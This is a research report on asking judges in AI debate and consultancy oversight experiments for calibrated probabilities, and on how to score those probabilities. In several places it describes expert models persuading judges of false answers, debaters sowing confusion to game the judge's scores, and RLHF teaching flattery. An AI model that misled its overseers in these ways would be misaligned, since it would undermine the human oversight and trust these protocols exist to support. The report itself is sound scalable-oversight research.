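# Asking debate and consultancy judges for calibrated probabilities

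## Debate, consultancy and the reasons to ask for a probability

Debate and consultancy test whether a judge can pick the right answer to a question with help from experts who know more than the judge but may not be honest. In a debate, two experts argue for opposite answers and the judge decides between them. In a consultancy, one expert, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. AI safety researchers run these experiments because people now ask AI systems questions whose answers they cannot check, and because developers train those systems partly on ratings of their answers. If the raters cannot tell a true answer from a plausible false one, the training rewards answers for being plausible rather than true. Research on how weaker supervisors can oversee stronger systems is called scalable oversight.

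*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea of training AI systems to win arguments against each other before a human judge. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a judge who would never have found a flaw alone can still recognise it once the opponent points it out. The claim needs empirical testing, but the dialogue systems of 2018 argued too badly for that. Irving et al. therefore suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, so that their greater knowledge stands in for better reasoning.

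### A story the judge cannot read

Much of the later work follows the design of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Its questions are hard ones about public-domain science fiction stories, taken from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. A question counted as hard if most readers given 45 seconds with the story chose the wrong answer and every reader given unlimited time chose the right one. Each question came with two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The experts read the whole story, about 27,700 characters on average, and the judge read none of it. General knowledge hardly helps the judge, since the plots are invented. In 91% of the debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

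The judge could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 from the story, which the software marked as verbatim. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran the same task with language models as the experts. They explained that without quotes, the expert on the wrong side could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

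In the 2023 study, human experts, many of them from New York University's debate team, argued the cases, and judges got 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies right. Later studies used other material. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used true-or-false claims about COVID-19, on which many judges already held strong views, and found 70.1% accuracy after debate and 60.0% after consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had 507 people judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. It relied on the model's greater ability rather than on hiding text from the judges. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% when people read a debate on the claim, but did not rise with consultancy.

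### Why the consultant is wrong half the time

In a standard consultancy, the experimenters choose which answer the consultant argues for. Michael and colleagues chose it at random, and Khan and colleagues ran every question twice, once for each answer. Either way, the consultant argues for the wrong answer in half of the sessions.

Assigning the consultant's answer by coin toss keeps the comparison with debate fair. In a debate, one side always argues for the right answer and the other for the wrong one, so an expert's support for an answer is no evidence that it is correct. A consultant who was usually right would let a judge do well by agreeing with everything. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on tasks with a hidden article, the model in the consultant's role picked the correct answer 88% of the time when free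 to choose. A judge who always agreed with that consultant would score 88%, compared with 50% if a coin toss assigned the answer.

Consultancy is meant to imitate reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings, in which a rater faces one expert and hears no opponent. Such training may teach a model to say convincing false things, for instance to flatter the rater's opinions. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as the worst case of this by assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time, instead of waiting for deception to appear. Their human consultants fooled the judge in 40% of the sessions where they were assigned the wrong answer.

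Kenton and colleagues themselves thought that assigning the expert's answer by coin toss probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, preferred open consultancy, in which the expert argues for the answer it has chosen, because forcing an expert to defend an answer it would not endorse makes consultancy artificially weak. Their version of debate still beat open consultancy on three of five pairings of models. The coin-toss version seems best understood as a measure of how well a judge resists a one-sided advocate, and it is a weaker guide to how a judge would do with an ordinary adviser who is mostly right.

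The choice also changes what a judge should believe before reading the argument. When a coin toss assigns the consultant's answer, the consultant's support is no evidence for that answer, and the judge should start at 50%. With an open consultant who is right 88% of the time, a judge who knows that record should start near 88% and lower the estimate only if the argument looks bad.

### Two judges with the same verdicts

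The accuracies above are all based on verdicts, the answers judges pick with no degree of certainty attached. Suppose two judges each decide ten cases and get eight right, so both score 80%. Now suppose the experimenter also asks how sure they are of each answer, and the first judge always says 80% while the second always says 99%.

A judge's *credence* is the probability the judge gives to a particular answer. *Confidence* is the probability the judge gives to the answer they picked, so with two answers it runs from 50% to 100%. For example, a judge who gives answer A a credence of 20% has picked answer B with 80% confidence. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgments made at that confidence that are right. The first judge, who says 80% and is right 80% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, while the second is overconfident by 19 percentage points.

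The gap matters when someone acts on the answers. Suppose acting on a right answer gains 1 unit and acting on a wrong one loses 10. Acting is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 10/11, or about 91%. The first judge's figure gives an expected result of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 per case, so a user who trusts it doesn't act. The second judge's figure gives 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = +0.89, so a user who trusts it acts, and loses 1.2 per case on average because the answers are right only 80% of the time.

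A single case is not enough to check calibration, and the number of cases needed depends on the probability the judge states. If the second judge's 99% were accurate, two or more errors in ten independent cases would happen about 0.4% of the time, so that many errors would be enough to seriously doubt it. A calibrated judge who said 90% throughout would make two or more errors in ten about 26% of the time, so detecting overconfidence at that level takes far more sessions.

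### What a probability adds

The simplest reason to ask for a probability is that it lets a judge answer "50%" when the session hasn't settled the question. Some debates end with both sides sounding equally good, or equally incomprehensible. A judge who has to choose a side will then guess, and the guess will be recorded in the same way as a confident verdict.

Michael and colleagues based a safety argument on this. In earlier human debates on physics puzzles, run by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, a dishonest debater could produce a long argument with many steps. Both debaters knew that the argument was wrong, but neither could say with confidence which step contained the mistake. More capable experts may produce more such arguments, which no judge will be able to resolve. But if the judge responds to confusion by staying near 50%, whoever uses the judgments can treat those questions as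 undecided. Debate then fails gracefully, because it leaves more questions unanswered without presenting false answers as established. Irving and colleagues had made the same distinction five years earlier when they wrote, "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous."

The argument requires only that the judge not be confidently wrong. A judge like the second one above, who says 99% whatever happens, gives the user no warning. Michael and colleagues made the same point and added that their own judges still had trouble at the high end of the scale.

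Debaters can also have an incentive to keep the judge uncertain. In the 2023 study, a debater's score depended on the judge's final probability for that debater's answer, so a debater heading for 10% would gain by confusing the issue until the judge retreated to 50%. Well-trained debaters might learn to do this often, and graceful failures would then become common. Irving and colleagues had a similar worry, that debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know. Michael and colleagues described a fallback in which judges decide only when one side has positively proved its case. This would sacrifice much of the appeal of debate, which was that a claim gains credit when a capable opponent fails to refute it.

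On the other hand, graded judgments may remove one temptation to mislead. Irving and colleagues compared a debater who is losing under a win-or-lose rule to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight. The fight lowers the player's expected score but raises the chance of winning, which is all that counts. If the judge awards points on a continuous scale, such a gamble lowers the debater's average reward. Irving and colleagues noted that scoring this way is harder for the judge.

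The question also matters in practice for training, where a judge's decisions can serve as the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a critic arguing against each solution and a weaker model as the judge. They sampled the judge eight times and used the solver's share of the votes as its reward, so six votes of eight gave 0.75. A wrong solution that wins all eight votes gets the full reward of 1, while one that wins four gets 0.5, so training reinforces the mistake less.

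Probabilities also allow the experimenter to set doubtful cases aside, but calibration alone is not enough for this. The judge who says 80% every time is perfectly calibrated and gives no hint about which two of the ten verdicts are wrong. A third judge might say 96% in fifty cases and be right in 48, and say 64% in another fifty and be right in 32. This judge is also perfectly calibrated and right 80% of the time, but the user can send the second fifty cases to someone with more time or access to the story and keep fifty answers that are 96% accurate. Real judges can manage something like this. When Khan and colleagues dropped every judgment below 75% confidence from one form of debate, they kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%.

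The last reason to ask for a probability is that human sessions are slow to collect, and a verdict shows only whether the judge was right or wrong in each one. At about 11 minutes each, the 896 sessions of Rahman and colleagues took roughly 160 hours of judging (own arithmetic). The 2023 comparison of human debate with human consultancy used 250 sessions, and a gap of ten percentage points was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

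A probability can record changes in a judge's belief that a verdict misses. A judge who goes from 90% sure of the wrong answer to 55% sure of it has moved a long way toward the truth, but still gives the wrong verdict. Among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19, Rahman and colleagues found that 58.6% moved toward the truth over a debate, while only 24.1% changed their answer. Subtracting the second figure from the first (own arithmetic) shows that at least 34% moved toward the truth without changing their answer. The true share is probably higher, since some of the judges who changed their answer switched to the wrong one. This extra detail is less useful if judges use the scale carelessly, because their probabilities are then partly noise.

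### Studies that counted verdicts

The human studies described here all collected a degree of confidence along with the answer, but studies with model judges often have not. Kenton and colleagues ran one of the largest comparisons of protocols (the rules by which experts inform a judge), with nine tasks and about five million model calls. They evaluated the protocols mainly by the accuracy of verdicts. They prompted the judge to finish with answer 1 or answer 2 and did not ask for a probability. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues still scored their judges on correct and incorrect verdicts. The 2026 training study averaged votes but still measured the quality of its judge as a yes-or-no classifier.

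Accuracy is enough for some purposes and is easy to compare across studies, but it doesn't show how confident the judge was in each verdict. This limits what we can learn from one of the more worrying results from 2024. Kenton and colleagues found that in open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to side with the consultant when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. A judge who gave the wrong answer a probability of 55% could have flagged the case for a second look, unlike one who gave it 99%, but the verdicts alone don't distinguish between them.

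## How to ask human judges for their confidence

An experimenter who asks a judge for a probability has to decide what the judge can enter, when to ask, and who sees the answer. The four human studies differ in these choices, some of which limit how the probabilities can be interpreted.

| Study | What the judge enters | When |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | A probability for each answer, adding to 100% | Before any argument, after each round, at the end |
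| Khan and colleagues | A probability from 5% to 95% in steps of 5, but never 50% | At the end |
| Rahman and colleagues | True or false, then a confidence rating from 0 to 100 | Before and after the session |
| Carro and colleagues | One of two statements, then a confidence rating from 0 to 100 | Before and after the session |

### The response scale

A split such as 70% for A and 30% for B includes the verdict. A verdict followed by a 0–100 confidence rating isn't equivalent to such a split. Carro and colleagues told their judges that 0 meant not at all confident and 100 meant extremely confident. Suppose a judge picks "true" and enters 30. If 30 were the probability of being right, the judge would think "false" had a 70% chance and would have picked that. The judge must mean something else, probably "I lean this way but I hardly know".

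Rahman and colleagues' data fit that reading. They grouped sessions by the judge's first rating and published, for each group, the final accuracy and the shares of right and wrong answers that changed. By my calculation from those percentages, judges who began with a rating of 40 or less had the right answer before any argument in 34 of 60 debate sessions and 27 of 55 consultancy sessions, or 53% overall. If their ratings had been probabilities, at most about 40% would have been right. These judges were mostly guessing between two answers, which would make them right about half the time.

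One could convert the ratings to probabilities, so that 0 becomes 50%, 30 becomes 65% and 100 stays at 100%. But judges may not all read the scale the same way. One person enters 80 to mean an 80% chance, and another to mean "fairly sure". How the ratings are interpreted can change the conclusion. In one group of 89 people in the study by Carro and colleagues, the mean rating before the debate was 53, and 51% of the group had the right answer. Read as probabilities, the ratings match the group's accuracy almost exactly. After conversion, the mean becomes 77%, and the group looks overconfident by 26 percentage points (own arithmetic). Rahman and colleagues plotted ratings against accuracy as if the ratings were percentages. On such a plot, judges who are guessing, enter 20 and are right half the time look underconfident by 30 points.

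Ratings of this kind can still be used to rank answers. If answers with higher ratings are right more often, an experimenter can drop the low-rated ones without knowing what probability a rating of 60 represents. But a user can't know how often answers rated 60 will be right unless someone has measured it.

### Caps and missing values

An upper limit on the confidence judges can report keeps rare extreme reports from dominating the average score. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Under that rule, a judge who gives the right answer 0% scores minus infinity, which makes the average minus infinity too, regardless of the other scores. A limit of 99% makes the worst possible score −6.6, and the 95% limit that Khan and colleagues used would make it −4.3.

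Capping answers at 95% can make judges look underconfident when they are not. A judge who is 99% sure, and is right 99% of the time, has to enter 95% and looks underconfident by 4 points. This effect is at most 5 points and occurs only at the top of the scale, so it would not explain why judges who say 70% are right 85% of the time.

Forbidding 50% distorts the data the other way. A judge who has no idea must enter at least 55% for one of the answers but will be right half the time, and so looks overconfident by at least 5 points. Worse, the rule stops judges from entering 50% after a confusing debate, when it is the most useful reply they can give. The rule does guarantee a verdict in every session, but a simpler way to get one is to ask anyone who enters 50% which answer they would pick if they had to.

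Asking for a whole-number percentage from 1 to 99 seems a reasonable compromise. Even 99% may be too high, because judges are scored against answer keys, which contain mistakes. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the debaters, who had read the stories, rated the answer marked correct as no better than its rival in 10% of cases and as wrong or probably wrong in another 3%. From this, the researchers estimated the maximum accuracy at about 92.5%.

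### When to ask

Asking judges for their credence before they see any argument lets the analyst separate what they learned from what they already knew. Without this prior credence, the experimenter needs a second group of people for comparison. Khan and colleagues collected 480 judgments from people who saw only the question and the two answers, and about 60% of those judgments were right. That gives a baseline for judges in general, but it can't show whether any particular judge changed their mind.

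An analyst who knows a judge's prior can measure each change in credence. Michael and colleagues measured it in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of final to prior credence in the right answer. A judge who goes from 50% to 80% on the right answer gains log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits, and one who drops from 50% to 20% loses 1.32. A judge who always moves from 50% to 80% on one answer, and is right eight times in ten, gains 0.28 bits per session on average. Judges in that study gained 0.09 bits per round from human debates and 0.01 from human consultancies.

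Asking for confidence before the debate might also do harm, because people who have committed to an answer may be slower to give it up. None of the four teams compared sessions with and without the opening question, so the size of this effect in debates is unknown. In one condition, Carro and colleagues asked about a different claim on the same topic after the debate, which at least stops judges from simply repeating their first answer. But the two reports then concern different claims, so subtracting one from the other makes no sense.

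Asking judges for their confidence after every round shows when their views changed. Michael and colleagues found that in 8% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge had switched sides and ended the session at once, before either debater could answer the new reasoning. An experimenter who collects reports after every round, rather than only at the end, can see these switches and require another round after any of them, as the researchers recommended.

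### Showing judges what a number will cost them

In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges entered their probabilities next to a bar graph that showed the final score those probabilities would earn if A was correct and if B was correct. The table gives some of these scores, calculated for this report without the 0.05 penalty for each extra round.

| Credence in the favoured answer | Score if it is right | Score if it is wrong |
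|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 70% | −0.51 | −1.74 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 |

Raising a report from 90% to 99% adds 0.14 to the score if the answer is right and subtracts another 3.32 if it is wrong, so it raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 96%. People can see this in the bars, though few could work it out from the formula.

Khan and colleagues had less success when they showed judges an overall score during training. The score used a quadratic rule, which also rewards honest reports, but judges found it confusing, and many decided that always being as confident as possible would earn a high score. The researchers removed the score and told judges to aim for good calibration. The easy training questions may have contributed to the overconfidence. Judges saw the correct answer after each question, and when a judge is almost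 always right, the maximum of 95% is the best confidence to report. Judges could have learned a rule that worked in training and failed on the hard questions that followed.

Judges seem less likely to learn that lesson from a graph that shows the possible loss before they commit. But the judges who had the graph were still overconfident when they reported more than 90%, and neither team compared judges with and without a display, so any benefit is unmeasured.

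### Letting the experts see the number

Debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues could see the judge's probabilities and comments after every round, so they knew where the judge stood and could spend their limited space on the judge's actual doubts. In one session, the question was why a Russian spy had sold small arms to some Cubans. The judge's credence in the right answer started at 50%, fell to 30% after the opening statements, rose to 60% and finished at 99%. When it fell to 30%, the debater defending that answer wrote "Judge are u serious?" and went through the evidence again, answering the judge's questions about it. In pilot debates where judges could not take part, debaters sometimes repeated the same arguments and left basic confusions unaddressed.

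Only the last report counted towards the judge's score. The researchers noted that their scoring rule is proper at the earlier rounds too, meaning that an honest report gets the best score on average, and concluded that the judge "has no reason to misreport their beliefs to the debaters". That doesn't follow, because a proper rule rewards honesty only in the reports it scores. An unscored report affects the judge's result only through what the debaters do next, and a false one may lead them to give the judge more useful information.

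Suppose a calibrated judge is 80% sure of answer A (the numbers are invented). If the judge reports 80%, the debater for A relaxes, and the judge is 85% sure after the next round. If the judge instead reports 50%, both debaters present their best remaining quotes, and the judge ends up 90% sure. After the penalty for the extra round, the judge's expected final score is −0.66 with the honest report and −0.52 with the false one.

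Judges in the study were already steering the experts through their messages. In feedback sessions, Michael and colleagues collected tips such as telling AI debaters "only reply with quotes or I'll vote against you", and confronting a consultant with a story that favoured the opposite answer, because the consultant would then try harder. A low probability could work in the same way as the threat to vote against a debater.

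Judges might understate their confidence to keep the debaters working, but a false number can lead the debaters to address a doubt the judge doesn't have. With few rounds available, honesty may usually be the better policy. There is no evidence that judges misreported their confidence. The possibility matters mainly because the researchers drew their calibration curves from the reports of all rounds, to have more data at each level of confidence. Those curves show some underconfidence below 90% in human debates, which could mean that judges were too cautious or that they understated their confidence on purpose. The researchers also measured calibration on final reports alone, which avoids this problem.

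The simplest remedy is to let judges write to the experts but keep their probabilities private. Carro and colleagues did not tell the debaters the judges' initial beliefs. If the experts must see the probabilities, the experimenter can pick one round at random after the session and score it, so that every report might count. A false report then lowers the judge's expected score, though a judge might still accept a lower score to learn more later.

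### Leaderboards and other incentives

Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour, regardless of score, and motivated them with a leaderboard of average scores. Under a proper scoring rule, a judge maximizes their expected score by reporting their true confidence. But a judge who wants to finish first can improve their chances by taking risks instead of reporting honestly.

Suppose 19 judges, the number in that study, each judge ten separate debates and pick the right answer 80% of the time. If they all honestly report 80%, each has a 1 in 19 chance of finishing first, or about 5%. Now suppose one judge reports 95% every time. That judge's expected score per debate worsens from −0.72 to −0.92. But if the exaggerator makes no mistakes, which happens 11% of the time, they finish first even if an honest judge also has a perfect record. If they make one mistake, they still finish first as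 long as no honest judge has a perfect record. Overall, the exaggerator finishes first 14% of the time, nearly three times as often as they would by reporting honestly (own arithmetic).

Judges have less reason to exaggerate when they judge more debates. The study had 413 sessions, or about 22 per participant, and with 22 debates each, the exaggerator still comes first 9% of the time. With 100 debates each, the exaggerator would expect to make 20 mistakes but would need to make 11 or fewer just to score better than by reporting 80% on the same debates. The chance of making so few is about 1%.

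Real judges also differ in skill, and the weaker ones have more reason to gamble, because honest reports would leave them in the middle of the leaderboard. Such gambling would produce overconfidence at the top of the scale, where Michael and colleagues found it. But ordinary overconfidence would look the same, and the study had no comparison group without a leaderboard. The participants were also asked to maximise their average score, and many may have done so.

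A safer incentive is a small payment proportional to the judge's average score. Capping the reported probabilities keeps the worst score finite, so the experimenter can add a fixed amount that keeps the payment above zero. A prize for the top judge, or for everyone above some threshold, would again give judges a reason to gamble.

Judges may also stop early to avoid more work, even when continuing would improve their expected score. Michael and colleagues set the scoring penalty for an extra round low enough that a judge who was 90% sure would gain by continuing even if they expected to become only 92% sure. Yet judges had stopped after a single round in 25% of the debates they got wrong. The researchers suspected that they had failed to account for the time and effort of judging another round.

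### A wording to use, and faults to look for

The following question asks for one probability, from which the verdict follows:

> The author of this question marked one of these two answers as correct.
>
> A: [full text of the answer]
> B: [full text of the answer]
>
> How likely is it that A was marked correct? Enter a whole number from 1 to 99. Enter 50 if you cannot tell. Enter 80 if you would expect A to be correct in 80 out of 100 cases that looked like this one to you, or 20 if you would expect B to be correct in 80 of them.

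The box for the judge's probability should start empty, since a slider that starts at 50 records 50 for everyone who ignores it. After the judge replies, the screen should show the reply in words, with the full text of the favoured answer, for the judge to confirm. In a standard consultancy, the judge should know that a coin toss decided which answer the consultant defends. It is enough for most purposes to ask before the first argument and again at the end, with a sentence of explanation after the final reply. None of the four studies tested this wording, so a pilot is advisable.

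Some faults will turn up anyway, and they are common in data that others have collected with different questions.

- Many reports at exactly 50. Before the argument this is normal if the judge cannot know the answer, as with the hidden stories. After the argument, a 50 may express real doubt or a lack of interest, and the time spent and the written explanation help to tell which. Deleting all the 50s would throw away the honest ones.

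- Many reports at 100, or at whatever the maximum is. It is worth checking whether they come from a few people who enter the maximum nearly every time. Those people are using the scale to give a verdict, and their numbers add nothing to it.

- Confidence below 50 in the chosen answer. The question above rules this out, but separate ratings do not. About 13% of the sessions of Rahman and colleagues began with a rating of 40 or less (own arithmetic), and one group of 48 judges in the study by Carro and colleagues had a mean rating of 48.5 before the debate, so at least some of them were below 50. It is tempting to turn such a reply around and count 30 for "true" as 70 for "false". The low raters described earlier were right slightly more than half the time, so turning their answers around would make the data worse.

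- Confused answer labels. Khan and colleagues read the explanations behind all 161 wrong judgments in their main test and found that in 3% to 4% of them, five or six cases, the judge had meant to choose the other answer. Such slips are rare but expensive, because one made at 95% turns a log score of −0.07 into −4.32. Anyone who corrects them should read the explanations for the right answers as well. A judge can also land on the right answer by accident, and correcting only the unlucky slips would make the judges look better than they were.

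## How to score a judge's probabilities

The obvious scoring rule, which awards a judge the probability they gave to the right answer, rewards judges for exaggerating their confidence. Under this rule, a judge who gave the right answer 70% gets 0.7 points. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a weather forecaster paid this way, who can expect to earn the most by announcing a 100% chance of rain whenever they think rain is even slightly more likely than not. Similarly, a judge who is 70% sure of answer A can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points for reporting 70%, but 0.7 points for reporting 100%.

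### Rules that reward honesty

Under a *proper* scoring rule, no report has a better expected score than the honest one. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that plain accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. A judge who is 70% sure of A has the same expected accuracy whether they report 51%, 70% or 99%, since all three give the same verdict.

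The two strictly proper rules in common use are the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the judge's credence in an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Suppose the judge's true credence in A is q, and the judge reports p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

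The term q(1 − q) doesn't contain p, so the judge can't change it. The term (p − q)² is zero if the judge is honest and positive otherwise. A judge who is 80% sure and reports 95% therefore worsens their expected score by 0.15², or 0.0225.

The log score, the base-2 logarithm of the credence in the right answer, is never above zero, and higher is better. A judge who reports p when their true credence is q expects q log₂ p + (1 − q) log₂(1 − p). Subtracting this from what honesty would earn gives the expected loss:

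q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Michael and colleagues used it to prove that their own rule was strictly proper. The proof that it can't be negative uses the ratio of the reported probability to the true one for whichever answer turns out to be right. The ratio is p/q with probability q and (1 − p)/(1 − q) with probability 1 − q, so its average is p + (1 − p) = 1. The logarithm is a curve that flattens as it rises, so the average logarithm of a varying quantity is lower than the logarithm of its average, which here is log₂ 1 = 0. Misreporting therefore lowers the expected score unless the ratio is 1 for both answers, which happens only when the judge is honest. A judge who is 80% sure but says 95% loses 0.20 bits on average.

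Both proofs assume that judges care only about their expected score, but if the score is money, some will also care about risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of a payment of 100 minus 100 times the Brier score. A judge who believes 75% and reports it receives 93.75 if right and 43.75 if wrong, for an expected payment of 81.25. Reporting 50% guarantees 75, and a judge who dislikes risk enough will prefer that. Risk aversion usually moves reports toward 50%, whereas a leaderboard encourages judges to move them away from 50%.

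Liu and Saona mention randomising over fixed prizes as one remedy. The experimenter could turn the payment into a chance of winning one prize, averaging 81.25% for the honest report and 75% for the safe one. A judge who wants the prize would then maximise only that chance. Paying for the average of many sessions also helps, because luck largely evens out.

### What a confident mistake costs

The log and Brier scores differ most in how they treat a judge who was nearly certain and wrong.

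| Confidence in the wrong answer | Log score (bits) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | 0.25 |
| 75% | −2.00 | 0.56 |
| 95% | −4.32 | 0.90 |
| 99% | −6.64 | 0.98 |

If a judge raises its probability for a wrong answer from 95% to 99%, its Brier score rises by only 0.08 and cannot exceed 1. The same change lowers its log score by 2.32 bits, and the log score has no lower limit.

The choice of scoring rule can change whether a judge scores better than someone who knows nothing and always says 50%. For example, the earlier judge who is right 80% of the time and always says 99% has an average Brier score of 0.196, which is better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. But their average log score is −1.34, which is worse than the −1 from always saying 50%.

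Neither rule is mistaken, because they weight users differently. The probability above which a user should act, 91% in the earlier example, depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, explain that the Brier score averages the losses from bad decisions equally over all thresholds. The log score weights a threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 99% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. Accuracy uses only the 50% threshold, where both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that rankings under the two proper scores can differ for this reason.

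The same weighting affects small calibration errors. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that the Brier score penalises a small error equally at every true probability, while the log score penalises it more near 0% and 100%. The Brier penalty is 0.0016 both for saying 54% when the truth is 50% and for saying 99% when the truth is 95%. The log penalty is 0.005 bits for the first error and 0.060 bits for the second, which is about 13 times as large.

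The log score suits experiments where someone will rely on the difference between 95% and 99%, such as when a wrong answer would have serious consequences. It also needs an accurate answer key. If a judge always picks the correct answer and says 99%, but the key is wrong on three questions in a hundred, the average log score falls to −0.21, about a fifth of the way from perfect to the score for always saying 50%. The Brier score becomes 0.03, about an eighth of the way. For questions with arguable answers, or judges who sometimes click the wrong box, the Brier score seems the safer main measure. Calculating both takes little effort, but the experimenter should choose the main one before seeing the data.

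Some software avoids a log score of minus infinity by replacing any very small probability with a minimum value when it calculates the score. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, shows that a log score with such a floor is no longer proper. With a floor of 1%, a judge who is 98% sure has an expected score of −0.141 for reporting 98% and −0.133 for reporting 100%, because the floor shrinks the penalty for being wrong without reducing the reward for being right. This can be fixed by limiting the reported probabilities before scoring, so that 100% becomes 99% for one answer and 1% for the other. Reporting 100% then has an expected score of −0.147, which is worse than the −0.141 for reporting 98%.

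Some papers also use a Brier score twice as large. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) follows the original definition, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. With two answers, the squared errors are equal, so a wrong answer at 75% scores 1.125 instead of 0.5625. A reader can tell which version a paper uses by checking whether always saying 50% scores 0.25 or 0.5. The doubling doesn't affect rankings, but scores from different papers are comparable only once they use the same version.

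### Charging for another round

Without the penalty for extra rounds, a patient judge in the 2023 study could in principle have waited until the debaters had quoted the entire story. Michael and colleagues wanted to know what judges could learn with limited time, so the full score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability for the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue.

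The charge does not change the judge's incentive to make an honest final report. When the judge makes that report, t is already fixed, so they lose the same 0.05t whether they report 60% or 99%. The charge cancels when we subtract the expected score of a false report from that of an honest one, leaving the Kullback–Leibler divergence as before.

The charge does affect the decision to stop. Take the judge from the earlier example, who is 90% sure and would be 92% sure after one more round. Stopping now gives an expected score of 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.469, before any charges already incurred, and 92% gives −0.402. The gain of 0.067 is larger than the charge for another round. A rise to about 91.5% would be enough to break even. A judge at 50% needs a much larger rise, to about 63%, because the expected log score changes slowly near 50%.

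A judge with consistent beliefs can't expect their credence in A to go up on average, because if they did, they should raise it now. The benefit of another round comes from the chance that it will move the credence a lot in either direction. Suppose a judge at 90% thinks there is an 80% chance that the next round will take them to 95% and a 20% chance that it will take them down to 70%. The average is still 90%, but the expected score improves from −0.469 to −0.405, which is just enough to make continuing worthwhile. It is therefore useful for a judge to ask whether the next reply could change their mind, even a little, rather than whether they expect to feel surer afterwards.

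A proper rule may still give judges too little reason to keep working. Liu and Saona make this point about paid research, where a rule can make honest reporting the best strategy without making the information worth acquiring. Proper rules also differ in how strongly they reward gathering further evidence. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) looks for the bounded rule that best rewards a forecaster who can keep refining a prediction. The quadratic rule was best under one set of assumptions and the log rule under another, so theory gives no general reason to prefer the log score here. In a debate, the size of the charge and the effort of reading another round probably matter more than the choice between these rules.

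The charged score mixes the quality of the probabilities with the length of the session, so it is a poor measure of either. A study that uses it to motivate judges should also publish the average of log₂(p) and the average number of rounds separately.

### Splitting the Brier score

A single score doesn't show what a judge did wrong. The Brier score has the advantage that it splits into three parts with simple meanings, a result that *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces to work by Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and Murphy in 1973. To calculate them, the experimenter groups together all the judgments that gave answer A the same credence, and finds the share of each group in which A was right. Then

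Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty

The *calibration error* is the average squared gap between a group's credence and the share of that group in which A is right. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's share and the share over all questions. Both averages weight the groups by size. Resolution measures how far the judge's probabilities separate the cases where A is right from those where B is. *Outcome uncertainty* is s(1 − s), where s is the share of all questions for which A is right. On balanced questions, where A is right half the time, it is 0.25 regardless of the judge's probabilities. Weather researchers call the calibration error "reliability", which is confusing because a high value is bad.

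The table applies this to balanced questions. It includes three judges who are right 80% of the time, assuming they do equally well whether A or B is right.

| Judge | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Always 80% sure, right 80% of the time | 0 | 0.090 | 0.160 |
| Always 99% sure, right 80% of the time | 0.036 | 0.090 | 0.196 |
| 96% sure in half the cases, 64% in the rest, and right that often | 0 | 0.116 | 0.134 |

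A judge who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, since A is right in half of the cases, but is also useless, because they could give that answer without reading the debate. Calibration alone therefore can't show that a protocol works, and any study that reports good calibration has to show some resolution as well.

The table also shows that two judges can have very different Brier scores but the same calibration. Khan and colleagues read the lower Brier scores of their debate judges as a sign of better calibration, but picking the right answer more often would also lower the score. Telling these apart requires the split or a calibration curve.

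As *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* points out, resolution ignores direction. A judge who always gave 100% to the wrong answer would have the highest possible resolution, 0.25, because their reports separate the cases perfectly. The mistake would show up in their calibration error, which would be 1. Their reports would still be extremely useful to anyone who knew to reverse them.

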